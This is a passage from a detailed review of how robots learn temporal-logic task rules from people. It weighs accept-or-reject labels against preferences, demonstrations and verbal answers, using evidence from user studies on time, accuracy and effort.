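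A caption may not be enough to fix this. Another group in Nakajima's experiment saw a caption with each video saying whether someone was steering the robot, and their accuracy rose by only 2.9 percentage points. A note such as "ignore the dropped bowl" could have just as little effect. It would be safer to add a third answer to accept and reject, for when the robot botched the run. The learner would then discard that performance and repeat it, which would take about two more minutes.

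Most of the reassuring evidence about video comes from robots whose faults the researchers had minimised. Shankar and colleagues had a person control the robot's arm so that it would perform consistently, and Hauser and colleagues did the same with their walking robot. A household robot acting on its own will make more mistakes, so labels of its live performances could differ from labels of clean recordings more than these studies suggest.

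That is a reason to record performances and check them before anyone has to judge them. But the learner chooses each question based on the previous answer, so every run it might need has to be recorded in advance. With five objects, there are 326 possible runs, including those that leave some objects out. At 26 seconds to place and return each object, the robot could film them all in a little over nine hours with no user present. With eight objects, there are 109,601 possible runs, and only a simulator could produce the right one on demand.

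## Accept-or-reject labels compared with preferences

Many robotics researchers assume that people find it easier to choose the better of two behaviours than to judge one on its own. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) gives this as the reason comparisons are so widely used. If this holds for traces, a learner could reduce the burden by asking for preferences in place of some accept-or-reject labels, and Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues built their method to do this. For most temporal-logic rules, however, this seems unlikely to help, because preferences require more questions, each with two traces to watch. People also gave labels faster than preferences in two experiments that tried both formats on the same task.

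### What a preference rules out

The method rests on the assumption, mentioned earlier, that a trace that breaks the rule never ranks above one that keeps it. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call such preferences membership-respecting. Write φ(x) = 1 if trace x satisfies the rule φ, and φ(x) = 0 if it doesn't. The assumption is then

x ≼ y implies φ(x) ≤ φ(y),

where x ≼ y means that the person ranks y at least as high as x.

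Suppose the learner is deciding between "the plate goes before the bowl" and "the bowl goes before the plate", and shows the person one trace in each order. If the person prefers the plate-first trace, the learner drops the second rule, because it accepts the worse trace and rejects the better one. The opposite preference eliminates the first rule. Either answer leaves only one rule, but a label on just one of the traces would have done so too.

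Preferences are much less useful when one candidate is a stricter version of the other, as in the pickup-and-delivery example, where a preference eliminated neither formula. Similarly, a preference for plate then bowl over the bowl alone fits both the strict and looser table-setting rules. To eliminate the looser rule, the learner has to show two traces that a person with the strict rule in mind would reject, such as the bowl alone and the fork alone, and the person has to rank the fork at least as high as the bowl. A label on the bowl alone eliminates one of the two rules whether the person accepts or rejects it. Pairs in which one rule is stricter than the other are probably common among the rules a learner still has to separate late in a session.

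A preference puts two traces in order but doesn't show where the acceptable ones begin. As White, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a person answering a preference query can't say that A is better than B but both are bad. If the learner already knew a person's complete ranking of 16 traces, it could find that boundary with five labels by repeated halving. But sorting 16 traces takes at least 45 comparisons in the worst case, far more than the 11 labels saved.

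The assumption also implies that labelling both traces always gives the learner at least as much information about the rule as comparing them. If the person prefers A to B, the learner can rule out only the candidates that accept B and reject A. The person's labels could be accept for both, reject for both, or accept for A and reject for B, and any of these would also rule out all of those candidates. So once someone has watched both traces, a preference is worth asking for only if choosing between them is easier or more reliable than labelling both.

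### How many preferences replace one label

The learner chooses between asking for a label and asking for a preference using the formula described earlier, which assigns a fixed burden to each kind of question. In each round, it takes two remaining candidates and up to four traces that tell them apart, and prepares one question of each kind. It scores each question by dividing its burden by that of the more burdensome kind, then multiplying the result by the share of candidates that would remain. It favours the question with the lower score, sometimes assuming the least helpful answer and sometimes using past results.

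This score can favour a question that eliminates no candidates over one that halves them. If a label has a burden of 4 and a preference has a burden of 1, a label that halves the candidates scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A preference that eliminates none scores 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, and lower is better. The learner can therefore keep asking low-burden questions without making progress, which probably accounts for some of the large counts below.

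In the main simulation, a robot moves around a grid of coloured tiles. It is given the rules that it must avoid lava and reach a recharging tile, and it has to learn that after touching water it must visit a drying tile before it recharges. It learns this rule as a finite automaton. The simulated teacher ranks traces at random, subject to the membership-respecting assumption, and marks about a tenth of the pairs as incomparable. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues kept the cost of a preference at 1 and repeatedly doubled the cost of a label. They report that removing one label "adds an average of 2.03 preference queries each time the cost doubles".

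A second simulation used threshold rules, such as requiring a car to arrive within a certain time and keep a certain distance from other cars. The paper says that removing one membership query in this simulation adds 2.4 "membership queries". This must be a slip for "preference queries", since the sentence is about trading labels for comparisons. The figures from both simulations seem to be averages of the preference queries added per label saved as the burden assigned to a label rises from one level to the next, so neither is a fixed ratio.

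The appendix shows how much the rate depends on the rule for seven small automata from a standard benchmark. The last column below gives the number of preferences per label saved when a label is weighted eight times as heavily as a preference.

| Benchmark rule | Labels, when asking only for labels | Labels, with preferences allowed | Preferences | Preferences per label saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
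| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 12.1 |

Across all seven rules, the learner asked roughly six preference questions for each label it avoided. Rule 4 forbids a symbol from appearing more than twice in a row, as a rule for a robot might, and it took 84 preference questions to avoid about ten labels. For a larger version of that rule, with a six-state automaton, raising the penalty for requesting a label from 1 to 8 avoided 8.8 labels but added 184 preference questions, a worse rate of 21 for each label avoided.

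These results are no better than the headline figure, even though the simulated teacher's preferences were more meaningful. The researchers designed the teacher's ranking by hand for the benchmark. For example, when two sequences both break the rule, the teacher prefers the one that stayed fixable for longer. A real person's preferences might carry more or less information than these, and nobody has measured how many accept-or-reject labels one preference from a person can replace.

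The cost formula also leaves out equivalence queries, which a household user would find harder to answer than requests for labels or preferences. Asking for preferences did not reduce the number of equivalence queries, which was two for the grid task and about 23 for the largest automaton in the appendix.

### The break-even time

Even at the favourable rate of 2.03, preferences save time only if labels are very slow to decide. Let *v* be the time it takes to watch one trace, *d₁* the time to decide on a label, and *d₂* the time to decide on a preference. A label takes v + d₁ and a preference takes 2v + d₂. If r preferences replace one label, they save time when

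r(2v + d₂) < v + d₁, which means d₁ > (2r − 1)v + r·d₂.

This gives d₁ > 3.06v + 2.03d₂ for r = 2.03 and d₁ > 3.8v + 2.4d₂ for r = 2.4. The table uses an assumed time of three seconds for a person to choose between two traces.

| Trace | Viewing time | Label decision must exceed (r = 2.03) | Label decision must exceed (r = 2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, one per second | 4 s | 18 s | 22 s |
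| The mail robot's trip | 10 s | 37 s | 45 s |
| 26 steps, one per second | 26 s | 86 s | 106 s |
| Physical robot moving five objects, with reset | 130 s | 404 s | 501 s |

In Cakmak and Thomaz's experiment, people took about three seconds to give a label. People are unlikely to spend 18 seconds labelling a four-second trace but only three seconds choosing between two such traces. Replacing labels with preferences makes no sense for a physical robot.

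Preferences do better in this calculation if the person doesn't have to watch two new traces for each question. The learner could carry over the better trace from the previous question, or show two short timelines that people can take in at a glance. If the person watches only one new trace, the threshold falls to 1.03v + 2.03d₂, or about 10 seconds for the four-second trace. This is still more than three times as long as Cakmak and Thomaz's participants needed.

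Accuracy could change the result more than speed could. The exchange rate can be scaled by how much information an answer carries at a given error rate, the measure used earlier for noisy labels. If people get 5% of preferences and 10% of labels wrong, the rate falls from 2.03 to roughly 1.5. If they get 20% of labels wrong instead, it falls to about 0.8, so the learner would need fewer preferences than labels. For a four-second trace, preferences would then save time if a label took more than about five seconds to decide. This is only a rough scaling, but it shows that the case for preferences depends on people being several times worse at labels than at comparisons.

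### The evidence that people are bad at labels

Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write that people are "relatively bad at answering membership queries" and that preferences are less prone to mislabelling. They cite the same three works for both claims, but none of the three tested yes-or-no judgements of traces.

The first is Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. Its central claim is that preferences are more accurate but less informative than demonstrations. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues repeat this sentence almost word for word and credit it to Palan and colleagues, but replace "demonstrations" with "membership queries". The original claim is plausible, because steering a robot arm from a keyboard is awkward and produces clumsy examples, but it has no bearing on whether people can recognise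 an unacceptable trace. The 2019 user study had 15 participants and no accept-or-reject questions.

Burton, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Likert ratings*, asked 73 children aged five and six and 72 adults how trustworthy 30 faces looked. Some rated each face on a five-point scale. The others saw five faces at a time and picked the most and the least trustworthy. Everyone repeated the task in a second session, and both children and adults were more consistent between sessions when they picked from a set.

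A face has no correct trustworthiness score, so the experiment could measure consistency but not accuracy. The comparison also favoured the picking format, because people saw each face in five different sets but rated it on the scale only once per session. When the researchers pooled the adults' answers, the scale was slightly more reliable (0.98 against 0.95).

In the third work, a radiology study titled *Pairwise comparison versus Likert scale for biomedical image assessment*, readers judged the sharpness of ten versions of one chest X-ray, each with a different amount of digital blur. On a coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement with the true sharpness, pairwise comparison scored 1.0 and a ten-point scale scored 0.83. But the scale scored 0.99 when the researchers used only the order of its ratings. Readers could tell which images were sharper in either format, but they had trouble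 choosing numbers with the right spacing, which a yes-or-no label doesn't require.

Other research on comparisons also tests them against numerical scores rather than accept-or-reject labels. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports on seven tasks, each given to 100 online workers who either compared items or gave numerical answers. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks, with a median of 98 seconds against 181 in one of them, and it often led to fewer errors. This is good evidence that comparing is easier than precise scoring. Robotics papers often treat a yes-or-no label as a two-point rating scale, which may be how findings about scales turned into claims about labels.

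One argument against scales does apply to accept-or-reject labels. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) explains that some people score generously and others harshly, and that their standards can drift over time. A person's idea of an acceptable trace could drift too, for instance after a run of very bad ones. That seems a real risk for a vague rule such as "drive considerately", where comparisons might well be more reliable. The risk is smaller for "deliver each parcel before picking up the next", since the standard is part of the rule.

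People may still be bad at giving labels. The temporal-logic surveys described earlier measured errors in judging single traces, but the same people didn't also compare traces, so the surveys can't show which format people answer more accurately.

### Labels and preferences on the same task

Two experiments gave the same people both formats. White and colleagues had 20 volunteers train simulated bodies to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes labelling single clips as good or bad, and another 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips, in random order. The clips lasted one to two seconds.

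People gave 14.03 labels a minute but 8.7 preferences, so a label took 4.3 seconds and a preference 6.9. For the running task, a preference took more than twice as long as a label, mainly because many pairs looked almost the same. At 6.9 seconds each, the 2.03 preferences needed to replace one label would take 14 seconds, compared with 4.3 for the label. Labelling two clips would take 8.6 seconds, less than two seconds longer than comparing them, and under the membership-respecting assumption it would tell the learner at least as much about the rule.

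The clips were so short that people spent most of this time deciding. With longer traces, watching would take up most of the time, and a preference would take nearly twice as long as a label.

Participants also found giving preferences more demanding and more discouraging than giving accept-or-reject labels, but they were evenly split on which format they liked more. One person preferred comparing because it was more of a challenge.

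In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons studied 72 online participants who judged a simulated spacecraft. The craft had to land upright between two flags. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so this experiment is the closest of the group to a temporal-logic task. Participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to single videos and, in another part, chose the better of two. They took longer to choose between two videos, rated choosing as harder, and were less confident in their answers.

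The study also tested mental load indirectly. Participants had to press a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink, on the theory that people react more slowly when their minds are busy. Reaction times did not differ significantly between labelling and choosing. Koppol and colleagues suggest that slower tasks may have given people more chances to notice the circle, so the test may have missed a difference in mental load.

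Even so, these participants ranked choosing above thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a final vote on their preferred format. Another 72 people did the same exercise with image captions and ranked thumbs-up or thumbs-down above choosing. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues say that human teachers generally prefer to give preferences, but the evidence for this is mixed at best. Enjoyment also seems to be a poor guide to which format takes more effort. A designer who expects a long session might still care about enjoyment, especially if the method needs as many comparisons as the 153 that Shankar and colleagues required to cover every pair of robot settings.

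White and colleagues measured how well the simulated bodies performed after training, but neither experiment checked whether individual answers were right. For the same amount of human time, bodies trained on labels did about as well as those trained on preferences, or better. The advantage was clearest among the three best-performing participants in each task, which is a selective way to compare. The advantage came partly from speed, since people gave about 60% more labels than preferences.

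One result suggests that two answers may be too few. When one of the researchers trained the running body with different numbers of rating categories, three to seven worked better than two. This doesn't transfer directly, because the learner was estimating a score, whereas a temporal-logic rule only accepts or rejects. But a third button for "I'm not sure" would let people avoid guessing about borderline traces.

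Preferences are more clearly useful once the learner knows the rule, because many traces satisfy it and the person may like some more than others. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and then using comparisons for finer distinctions. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) recommends a similar order, with demonstrations first. A mail robot, for example, could learn from labels that it must carry one parcel at a time, and then learn from preferences which corridor to take.

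### When people prefer a trace that breaks their own rule

The membership-respecting assumption can also fail. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020), 31 people drew traffic rules for a robot on the map of a simulated factory. They could mark one-way and two-way roads, areas to avoid and speed-limit zones, and drew 21 rules on average. Each person then made up to 20 choices between two paths for the same errand. The first path offered for an errand followed all the person's rules, but the alternatives could break some. The screen showed how long each path would take and listed any prohibitions it broke.

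Thirty of the 31 people chose an alternative at least once, and people chose the alternative 44% of the time. Some of those paths broke no prohibition and only used the marked roads less, so the share that broke a rule may be lower than 44%. At first, the rules made the robot's errands take 81% longer than they would have with no rules. After people made their choices, the increase fell to 55%.

A learner that relied on the membership-respecting assumption would handle such answers badly. Suppose a user has drawn an area to avoid around a busy walkway. The path around it takes 90 seconds and the path through it takes 40. If the user chooses the shorter path, the learner eliminates every candidate rule that accepts the long path and rejects the short one, including the rule the user drew.

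Wilde and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each rule as a penalty measured in seconds. They assume the user chooses the path with the lower total of travel time and penalties for broken rules. Choosing the 40-second path shows that the penalty for crossing the walkway is at most 50 seconds. The robot keeps the rule but may break it to avoid a long enough detour. This suits rules that people want the robot to follow within reason. It would be a dangerous way to learn a rule that protects someone from injury, because a large enough time saving could outweigh any finite penalty.

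The same choices support the earlier suggestion that the wording of an accept-or-reject question matters. If users had been shown only the 40-second path, the right answer to "Does this follow your rules?" would have been no, but many of those who chose such paths would presumably have said yes to "Is this acceptable?" No experiment seems to have varied only this wording for robot traces, so the size of the difference is unknown. It would probably have been large in this study, because the instructions described the traffic rules as a guide for the robot, and people drew them before they could see how much time the rules would add. Almost half wanted to change their rules after seeing the paths.

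A preference can also conflict with the rule for reasons the user would not defend, such as the dislike of clumsy movement seen in *Residual Reward Models*. A person might prefer a smooth delivery to a jerky one even if the robot carried two parcels in the smooth one, and the learner would draw the wrong conclusion about carrying two parcels.

Some of Wilde and colleagues' participants were frustrated at having to choose between two bad paths. Others rejected a path that broke both a minor and a major rule, and the learner had no way of knowing that they would have allowed the minor breach by itself. For four of the 31 participants, no set of penalties could explain all their answers. More may have answered inconsistently with the model, since inconsistent answers don't always produce a visible contradiction.

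A designer could deal with several of these problems by having the robot ask for a label after a surprising choice. If the user picks the path through the walkway, the robot could ask whether it may go that way always, never, or only to save time. The first two answers translate directly into temporal logic. The third shows that the user wants a trade-off, which a yes-or-no rule about where the robot may go can't express.

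## Demonstrations and verbal answers

A demonstration lets a person show the robot a better way to do the task, and a verbal answer lets them explain that everything was fine except the second pickup. Someone giving a label or a preference can do neither, because they can only pick from the answers on offer. A demonstration usually takes much longer than a label, but one at the start can save the person many questions. A verbal answer takes only seconds, but the learner may misinterpret it and discard the true rule.

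### What a demonstration adds

For a learner that works by discarding candidate specifications, a demonstration is equivalent to an "accept" label on the same trace, because both eliminate the specifications that reject it. The advantage of a demonstration is that the person, rather than the robot, finds the trace. In the table-setting task described earlier, 20 of the 120 possible orders were correct, so a robot trying orders at random would need about six attempts to produce a correct one, while a person can show one straight away.

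A learner that estimates scores can get more from a demonstration, because every part of the movement is evidence of what the person values. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) presents DemPref, a method that uses demonstrations to form a rough picture of those values and then refines it with preference queries. In simulations, a learner that started with one demonstration needed 10 preferences to reach a level that took 20 to 35 without the demonstration.

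White and colleagues measured 6.9 seconds per preference. At that rate, answering the 10 to 25 questions saved would take one to three minutes. A demonstration took about half a minute in Cakmak and Thomaz's experiment, including the robot's request. More demonstrations did not always help. For a simulated robot arm, starting with three demonstrations instead of one slowed the learning, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations with that arm.

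### Why it leaves open what mattered

Demonstrations alone cannot eliminate a rule that is too loose. A rule that permits everything, for example, accepts every demonstration, so only a behaviour that the person rejects can eliminate it. Without rejections, a learner needs an assumption about why the person chose a particular demonstration. LtlTalk relies on the assumption that people do nothing unnecessary.

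Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh (2022), in *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, describe a robot that must reach a lamp within 15 seconds. A single demonstration of a route that avoids walls and water also satisfies "never step in water". As with the plate and the bowl earlier, it does not show whether the water mattered or wasn't in the way.

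Software that learns from a user's edits has the same difficulty. *ValiAssist* (2026) learns from the changes an instructor makes to feedback on students' programs. An edit shows what should change but not which other cases need the same change, so the instructor has to inspect the other cases that the inferred rule would affect.

People who learn from demonstrations notice this gap too. In their first experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz showed 12 people two videos of each of four tasks, such as stacking coloured circles, and let them question the experimenter before trying the tasks themselves. The participants asked about 10 questions per task, and 82% of the questions were about a feature of the task, such as whether the top circle had to be green. Only 14% asked for a judgement of an action, and 4% asked for another demonstration. The instructions required at least three questions per task,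 which probably inflated the total but would not explain why people so rarely asked for another demonstration.

### Why people don't demonstrate mistakes

A person could supply the missing rejections by showing the robot what not to do. Cakmak and Thomaz call this unnatural but don't test it. It is difficult partly because a useful bad example has to be wrong in only one way. To teach the robot that the plate comes before the bowl, the person has to put the bowl down first and do everything else correctly. If they also forget the knife, the robot can't tell which mistake the example was meant to show.

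The person also has to guess what the robot has learned incorrectly. Programmers face a similar problem when they correct a program that software has written from examples. They must work out why the program is wrong and then invent an input that produces the wrong output. In *Programming Not Only by Example* (Peleg, Shoham and Yahav, 2017), developers who could respond only with examples took a median of 71 to 168 seconds per round, depending on the task.

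People also make mistakes when they try to produce a trace with exactly the intended properties. In the STL experiment described earlier, a third of the trajectories that people drew without feedback broke the specification they were trying to follow. An accept-or-reject question avoids these problems because the robot produces the bad trace and the person only has to recognise it.

Some learners create bad examples from good ones. DialogueSTL, by Mohammadinejad and colleagues, treats every unfinished part of a demonstration as a failure, as LtlTalk does. It also inserts delays between the actions and asks the user whether each altered version is acceptable. One demonstration therefore yields several labels, but the user still has to judge the altered versions.

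### Five demonstrations, or one and 15 preferences

Bıyık and colleagues describe in detail the user study of DemPref that Palan and colleagues first published in 2019. Fifteen people used a keyboard to steer a real robot arm towards a target, keeping it low and away from a block. Each person trained the robot twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration followed by 15 preference queries. The researchers chose these numbers because a simulated teacher did about equally well with either method.

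Participants then watched the trained robots in a scene with a different layout. Significantly more of them thought the robot trained with DemPref did the task better, and significantly more would choose DemPref again. But they did not rate it as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), even though many had struggled to steer the arm.

Several participants complained about the wait, because the program took about 45 seconds to prepare each query, or more than 11 minutes over 15 queries. Another participant had trouble understanding the comparison questions. The ease rating reflects both waiting and answering, so it can't show whether choosing between two movements is easier than steering. DemPref might have scored better with a faster program. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

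The robots trained only on demonstrations often failed because they had learned the wrong priority. In several cases, the robot gave too much weight to avoiding the block. When the block was closer in the new scene, the robot did not try to reach the target. The participants had shown it how to do both, but their demonstrations did not make clear how much weight it should give to avoiding the block.

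### Telling people what the robot is unsure about

*Asking Smarter Questions* tests whether a robot gets better answers if it names the feature it is uncertain about. Twelve people trained a simulated arm to carry a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. They all knew that the arm should keep the mug upright, stay low, and avoid both the laptop and the person. The robot had already learned from simulated demonstrations, which neglected either the distance to the laptop or the distance to the person.

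The study tested two aids in four conditions, with neither aid, each aid alone, and both together. One aid changed the robot's starting belief so that the robot disregarded whatever the demonstrations had implied about the neglected feature. With the other, participants were told in one sentence that the robot was uncertain about a feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and were asked to focus on it. Each participant answered 20 preference queries in every condition, or 80 in all.

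Adding one sentence and correcting the starting belief each significantly improved what the robot learned, and the two together worked best. The sentence also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose clearer (p = 0.026). It reduced workload on the NASA-TLX from 24.7 to 17.6 with the ordinary starting belief, and from 25.1 to 17.2 with the corrected one. Changing the belief alone had no effect on workload.

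Participants did not significantly prefer the conditions with the explanation. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing all the goals. Simulations support their concern. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the explanation helped at first, but performance then declined because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. In the user study, the robot always named the right feature, so the results don't show the effect of a wrong explanation.

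Accept-or-reject questions need more caution. If a robot asks someone to focus on whether the plate came first, they may accept a trace in which the robot also put out a forbidden fork. A learner that treats the answer as a judgement of the whole trace would then delete the true rule. It would be safer for the robot to say that it is unsure about the order but still ask whether the whole trace was acceptable.

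The gap in physical demand mentioned earlier comes from comparing the two explanation conditions with guided-demonstration data from *Robots That Know What to Ask*.

| NASA-TLX score (0–100) | Preference queries | Guided demonstrations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

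The two groups of 12 came from separate studies, so differences in the people or the procedure could have affected the scores. Physical demand accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in overall workload. The rest of the gap is not evidence that giving preferences takes more mental effort, but with groups this small, a difference in either direction could easily go undetected.

### Labels, demonstrations and feature questions

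Cakmak and Thomaz's second experiment comes closest to directly comparing these kinds of question. Eighteen people each taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, add salt and pour soda. For each skill, they guided the robot's arm through two demonstrations, and the robot then asked two questions. At the end, participants ranked the kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Easiest | Hardest | Smartest | Least smart |
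|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 10 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Demonstration | 3 | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Feature | 5 | 7 | 13 | 1 |

The rankings for smartness differed significantly, but those for ease did not (p = 0.21). Each kind of question always went with the same skill, so people may have been reacting partly to the skill itself, which involved cereal, salt or soda. Still, label questions had the shortest answer times and the most votes for easiest.

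Feature questions were harder to understand, and the five people who had trouble with them were all non-native English speakers. Another participant couldn't answer yes or no when the robot asked whether it could pour from different heights, because the answer depended on the circumstances. Fifteen of the 18 participants still gave plain yes-or-no answers to the feature questions. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend letting people answer "sometimes", so that the robot doesn't learn a false rule from a conditional answer.

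The experiment also shows that demonstrations can miss valid behaviours. The robot asked about pouring cereal from a valid direction that nobody had demonstrated, probably because the arm was awkward to move there. A learner that relied on demonstrations might have concluded that this direction was wrong, but one label was enough to show that it was allowed.

### Asking what is wrong with a trace

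Roy and Huang apply verbal questions directly to temporal logic. Their learner can ask about five kinds of problem: something forbidden happened, something required is missing, events came in the wrong order, a task is unfinished, or something happened too often or not often enough. Each kind of problem corresponds to a family of formulas. If the person says yes and answers a more specific follow-up question, the learner must translate that answer into a formula. Roy and Huang assume that this translation is correct.

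The learner can use the answer to decide which candidates to compare first, or to search only the candidates that fit the answer. The table shows the results with a simulated teacher when the learner compares every remaining candidate. The figure before each slash is for free traces, and the figure after it is for environments.

| Use of the answer | Average labels, correct answers | True rule found, wrong answers |
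|---|---|---|
| No verbal questions | 16.2 / 12.5 | not applicable |
| Kind of problem, used for ordering | 16.0 / 12.4 | 100 of 100 / 80 of 80 |
| Kind of problem, used for restriction | 14.6 / 10.5 | 74 of 100 / 43 of 80 |
| Specific requirement, used for restriction | 14.1 / 11.9 | 58 of 100 / not reported |

The label averages in the last row cover only the rules for which the teacher had a specific requirement to give. Without hints, those rules took 16.0 labels on free traces and 13.7 in environments. Giving the kind of problem as well as the specific requirement saved almost no additional labels.

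Restricting the search by the kind of problem saves 1.6 labels on free traces, or about 40 seconds at 25 seconds per label. Cakmak and Thomaz measured 7.17 seconds per answer, so if the person has to go through all five questions, answering takes about 36 seconds, which is almost all of the time saved. For 10 of the 20 rules tested on free traces, no question type fitted and the teacher answered "unsure".

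Using the answer only for ordering is safe but barely reduces the number of labels. It helps more when the learner stops early. Under the three-rival stopping rule, correct answers raised the number of successful runs in environments from 40 to 64 out of 80, because they brought more useful candidates onto the shortlist.

### Comments on a movement

People can also say in their own words what they would change. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) had 10 people train a robot arm to fetch a spoon without passing over a pan. For 20 rounds, participants watched one movement and typed a comment such as "move farther from the stove". For another 20, they watched two movements and chose the better one.

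Commenting took 11.3% less time per answer than comparing, including the typing, and participants' average ratings of the system were 23.9% higher. Nine of the 10 participants found comments time-efficient, while only one said this about comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, and only six found comments convenient. Commenting time also varied more, presumably because some movements had an obvious fault and others did not.

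Most of the time saved probably comes from watching one movement instead of two. An accept-or-reject label also requires watching only one movement, and it takes no typing, so comments would probably be slower than labels and would need to provide enough extra information to make up for this.

It isn't clear that verbal comments would reduce the burden on people teaching a temporal-logic learner. "Move farther from the stove" doesn't give a minimum distance or show whether the movement broke a rule or just could have been better, so the learner might have to ask a follow-up question about each comment. It may also misunderstand the comment. In simulations, Yang and colleagues' program matched test comments to the right direction of change about 83% to 85% of the time.

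### Marking the faulty part

Marking a fault takes less interpretation than describing it. Peleg and colleagues had three groups, totalling 32 developers, guide a program-writing tool towards a correct program. One group could only give examples of the right output, another could only mark pieces of the suggested code to keep or remove, and the third could do both. The table gives medians for the two groups limited to one form of feedback.

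| Programming task | Examples: seconds per round | Examples: rounds | Marking: seconds per round | Marking: rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each number occurs | 132 | 2 | 60 | 8 |
| Count non-empty lines | 168 | 2 | 61 | 9.5 |
| Find the most frequent word | 71 | 4 | 50 | 15 |

Marking made each round significantly quicker but took many more rounds, and total time did not change significantly. Counting only rounds would have made marking look far more burdensome than it was. Developers who could give only examples were frustrated when unwanted pieces of code reappeared. One complained that the tool kept using an operation "no matter what I do".

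Developers who could only mark code also accepted more wrong programs. Among sessions that ended with an accepted program, the program was correct in 28 of 32 with examples alone, 18 of 24 with marking alone and 24 of 29 with both. Peleg and colleagues conclude that a tool should offer both examples and marking.

A user who can't read a temporal-logic formula well enough to mark parts of it could still mark a step in a trace. Suppose they reject *pickup, pickup, deliver*. One possible rule forbids a second pickup before the delivery. Another allows two pickups in a row if two deliveries follow. Both rules reject the trace, so the label alone doesn't show which one the user has in mind. If the user marks the second pickup as the step after which the task could no longer succeed, the learner can discard the second rule, because it would still accept the trace if two deliveries followed. Nobody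 seems to have tested this with users, and it would not work when the error is a missing event, because there is no step to mark.

Cakmak and Thomaz suggest a simpler version, in which the robot performs a small part of the task at a time and asks whether it is correct so far. The person doesn't need to describe or locate the fault, but has to answer several questions about one trace.

### How a misunderstood answer excludes the true rule

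An answer can be true in everyday English and still mislead the learner. Suppose a user wants each delivery to happen in the step right after the pickup. They accept the trace *pickup, deliver* and reject one containing only *pickup*. The learner asks whether something required is missing, and the user naturally says yes.

Roy and Huang's list puts "deliver at the next step" in the ordering family. The missing-events family includes only looser rules, such as "deliver at some later step". If the learner uses the answer to restrict its search, it searches the missing-events family first and sets the true rule aside.

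Further labels may never correct the mistake. The trace *pickup*, an idle step, *deliver* would expose it, because the user would reject the late delivery. But every rule in the family that fits the two labels accepts this trace, and the learner asks only about traces on which its remaining candidates disagree, so it would not ask about this one. It widens the search only when no candidate in the family fits the labels. The learner therefore ends up with the looser rule unless one of the opening traces included a late delivery.

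The more specific follow-up question could prevent this. Even a vague reply, such as "a delivery should follow the pickup", would keep the true rule in the search, because a delivery at the next step does follow the pickup. A reply that is too strict causes the problem because the learner then discards rules that allow more than the reply does.

The wording of a question can lead a user to give an answer that the system misinterprets. For the command "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube", DialogueSTL generates nine possible formulas and asks whether the two actions should happen in sequence. A yes rules out six of them. But Mohammadinejad and colleagues also suggest asking whether turning on the lamp and then picking up the cube is acceptable, and they treat a yes the same way. A user who doesn't care about the order would say yes, and the system would wrongly make the order compulsory.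 Mohammadinejad and colleagues describe tests with an oracle user, a simulated teacher that would not give this misleading yes.

Some of the failures in Roy and Huang's experiments are less serious than the counts suggest. In one, the learned formula differed from the true one only on the empty trace. But Roy and Huang chose the wrong specific requirements to conflict with the true rule on as few short traces as possible, and people's mistakes may be larger.

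Asking for one more label after a verbal answer could catch many of these errors. The learner could show a trace on which the candidates it would exclude and those it would keep give different labels. In the delivery example, it would show the late delivery and ask whether that was acceptable. This would take about 25 seconds, more than half the time the verbal answer saved.

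## Fatigue, interruptions and the length of a session

The session times estimated earlier leave out fatigue. Effort accumulates with each question, and closely spaced questions leave less time to recover. If the person is also cooking or watching television, every question takes attention away from that activity.

### Tiredness, boredom and practice

People usually answer faster as a session goes on, but an experimenter can't tell why from speed alone. Practice makes people faster and at least as accurate. Bored people may also speed up because they look less carefully, while tired people tend to react more slowly and make worse decisions. The experimenter therefore also has to measure accuracy, or at least consistency. *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling* tests consistency by including the same sequence of four choices twice. It treats less consistent answers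 the second time as a sign of fatigue and more consistent ones as a sign of learning.

Rest helps people who are tired but may do little for people who are bored, and people may also speed up without being either. *FARPLS* reports that people spent less time on each pair as the session went on, and attributes this to their getting used to the task and to their own criteria.

People who get faster as they answer can make much of that gain right after the first question. In *An exploration of the non-iterative time trade-off method to value health states*, people made a series of choices between descriptions of health. Depending on the version, the median time was 72 to 120 seconds for the first choice, 13 to 21 for the second and 10 to 16 for the twelfth. If a robot's user needs an extra minute to understand the first trace, a 7-minute session becomes an 8-minute one.

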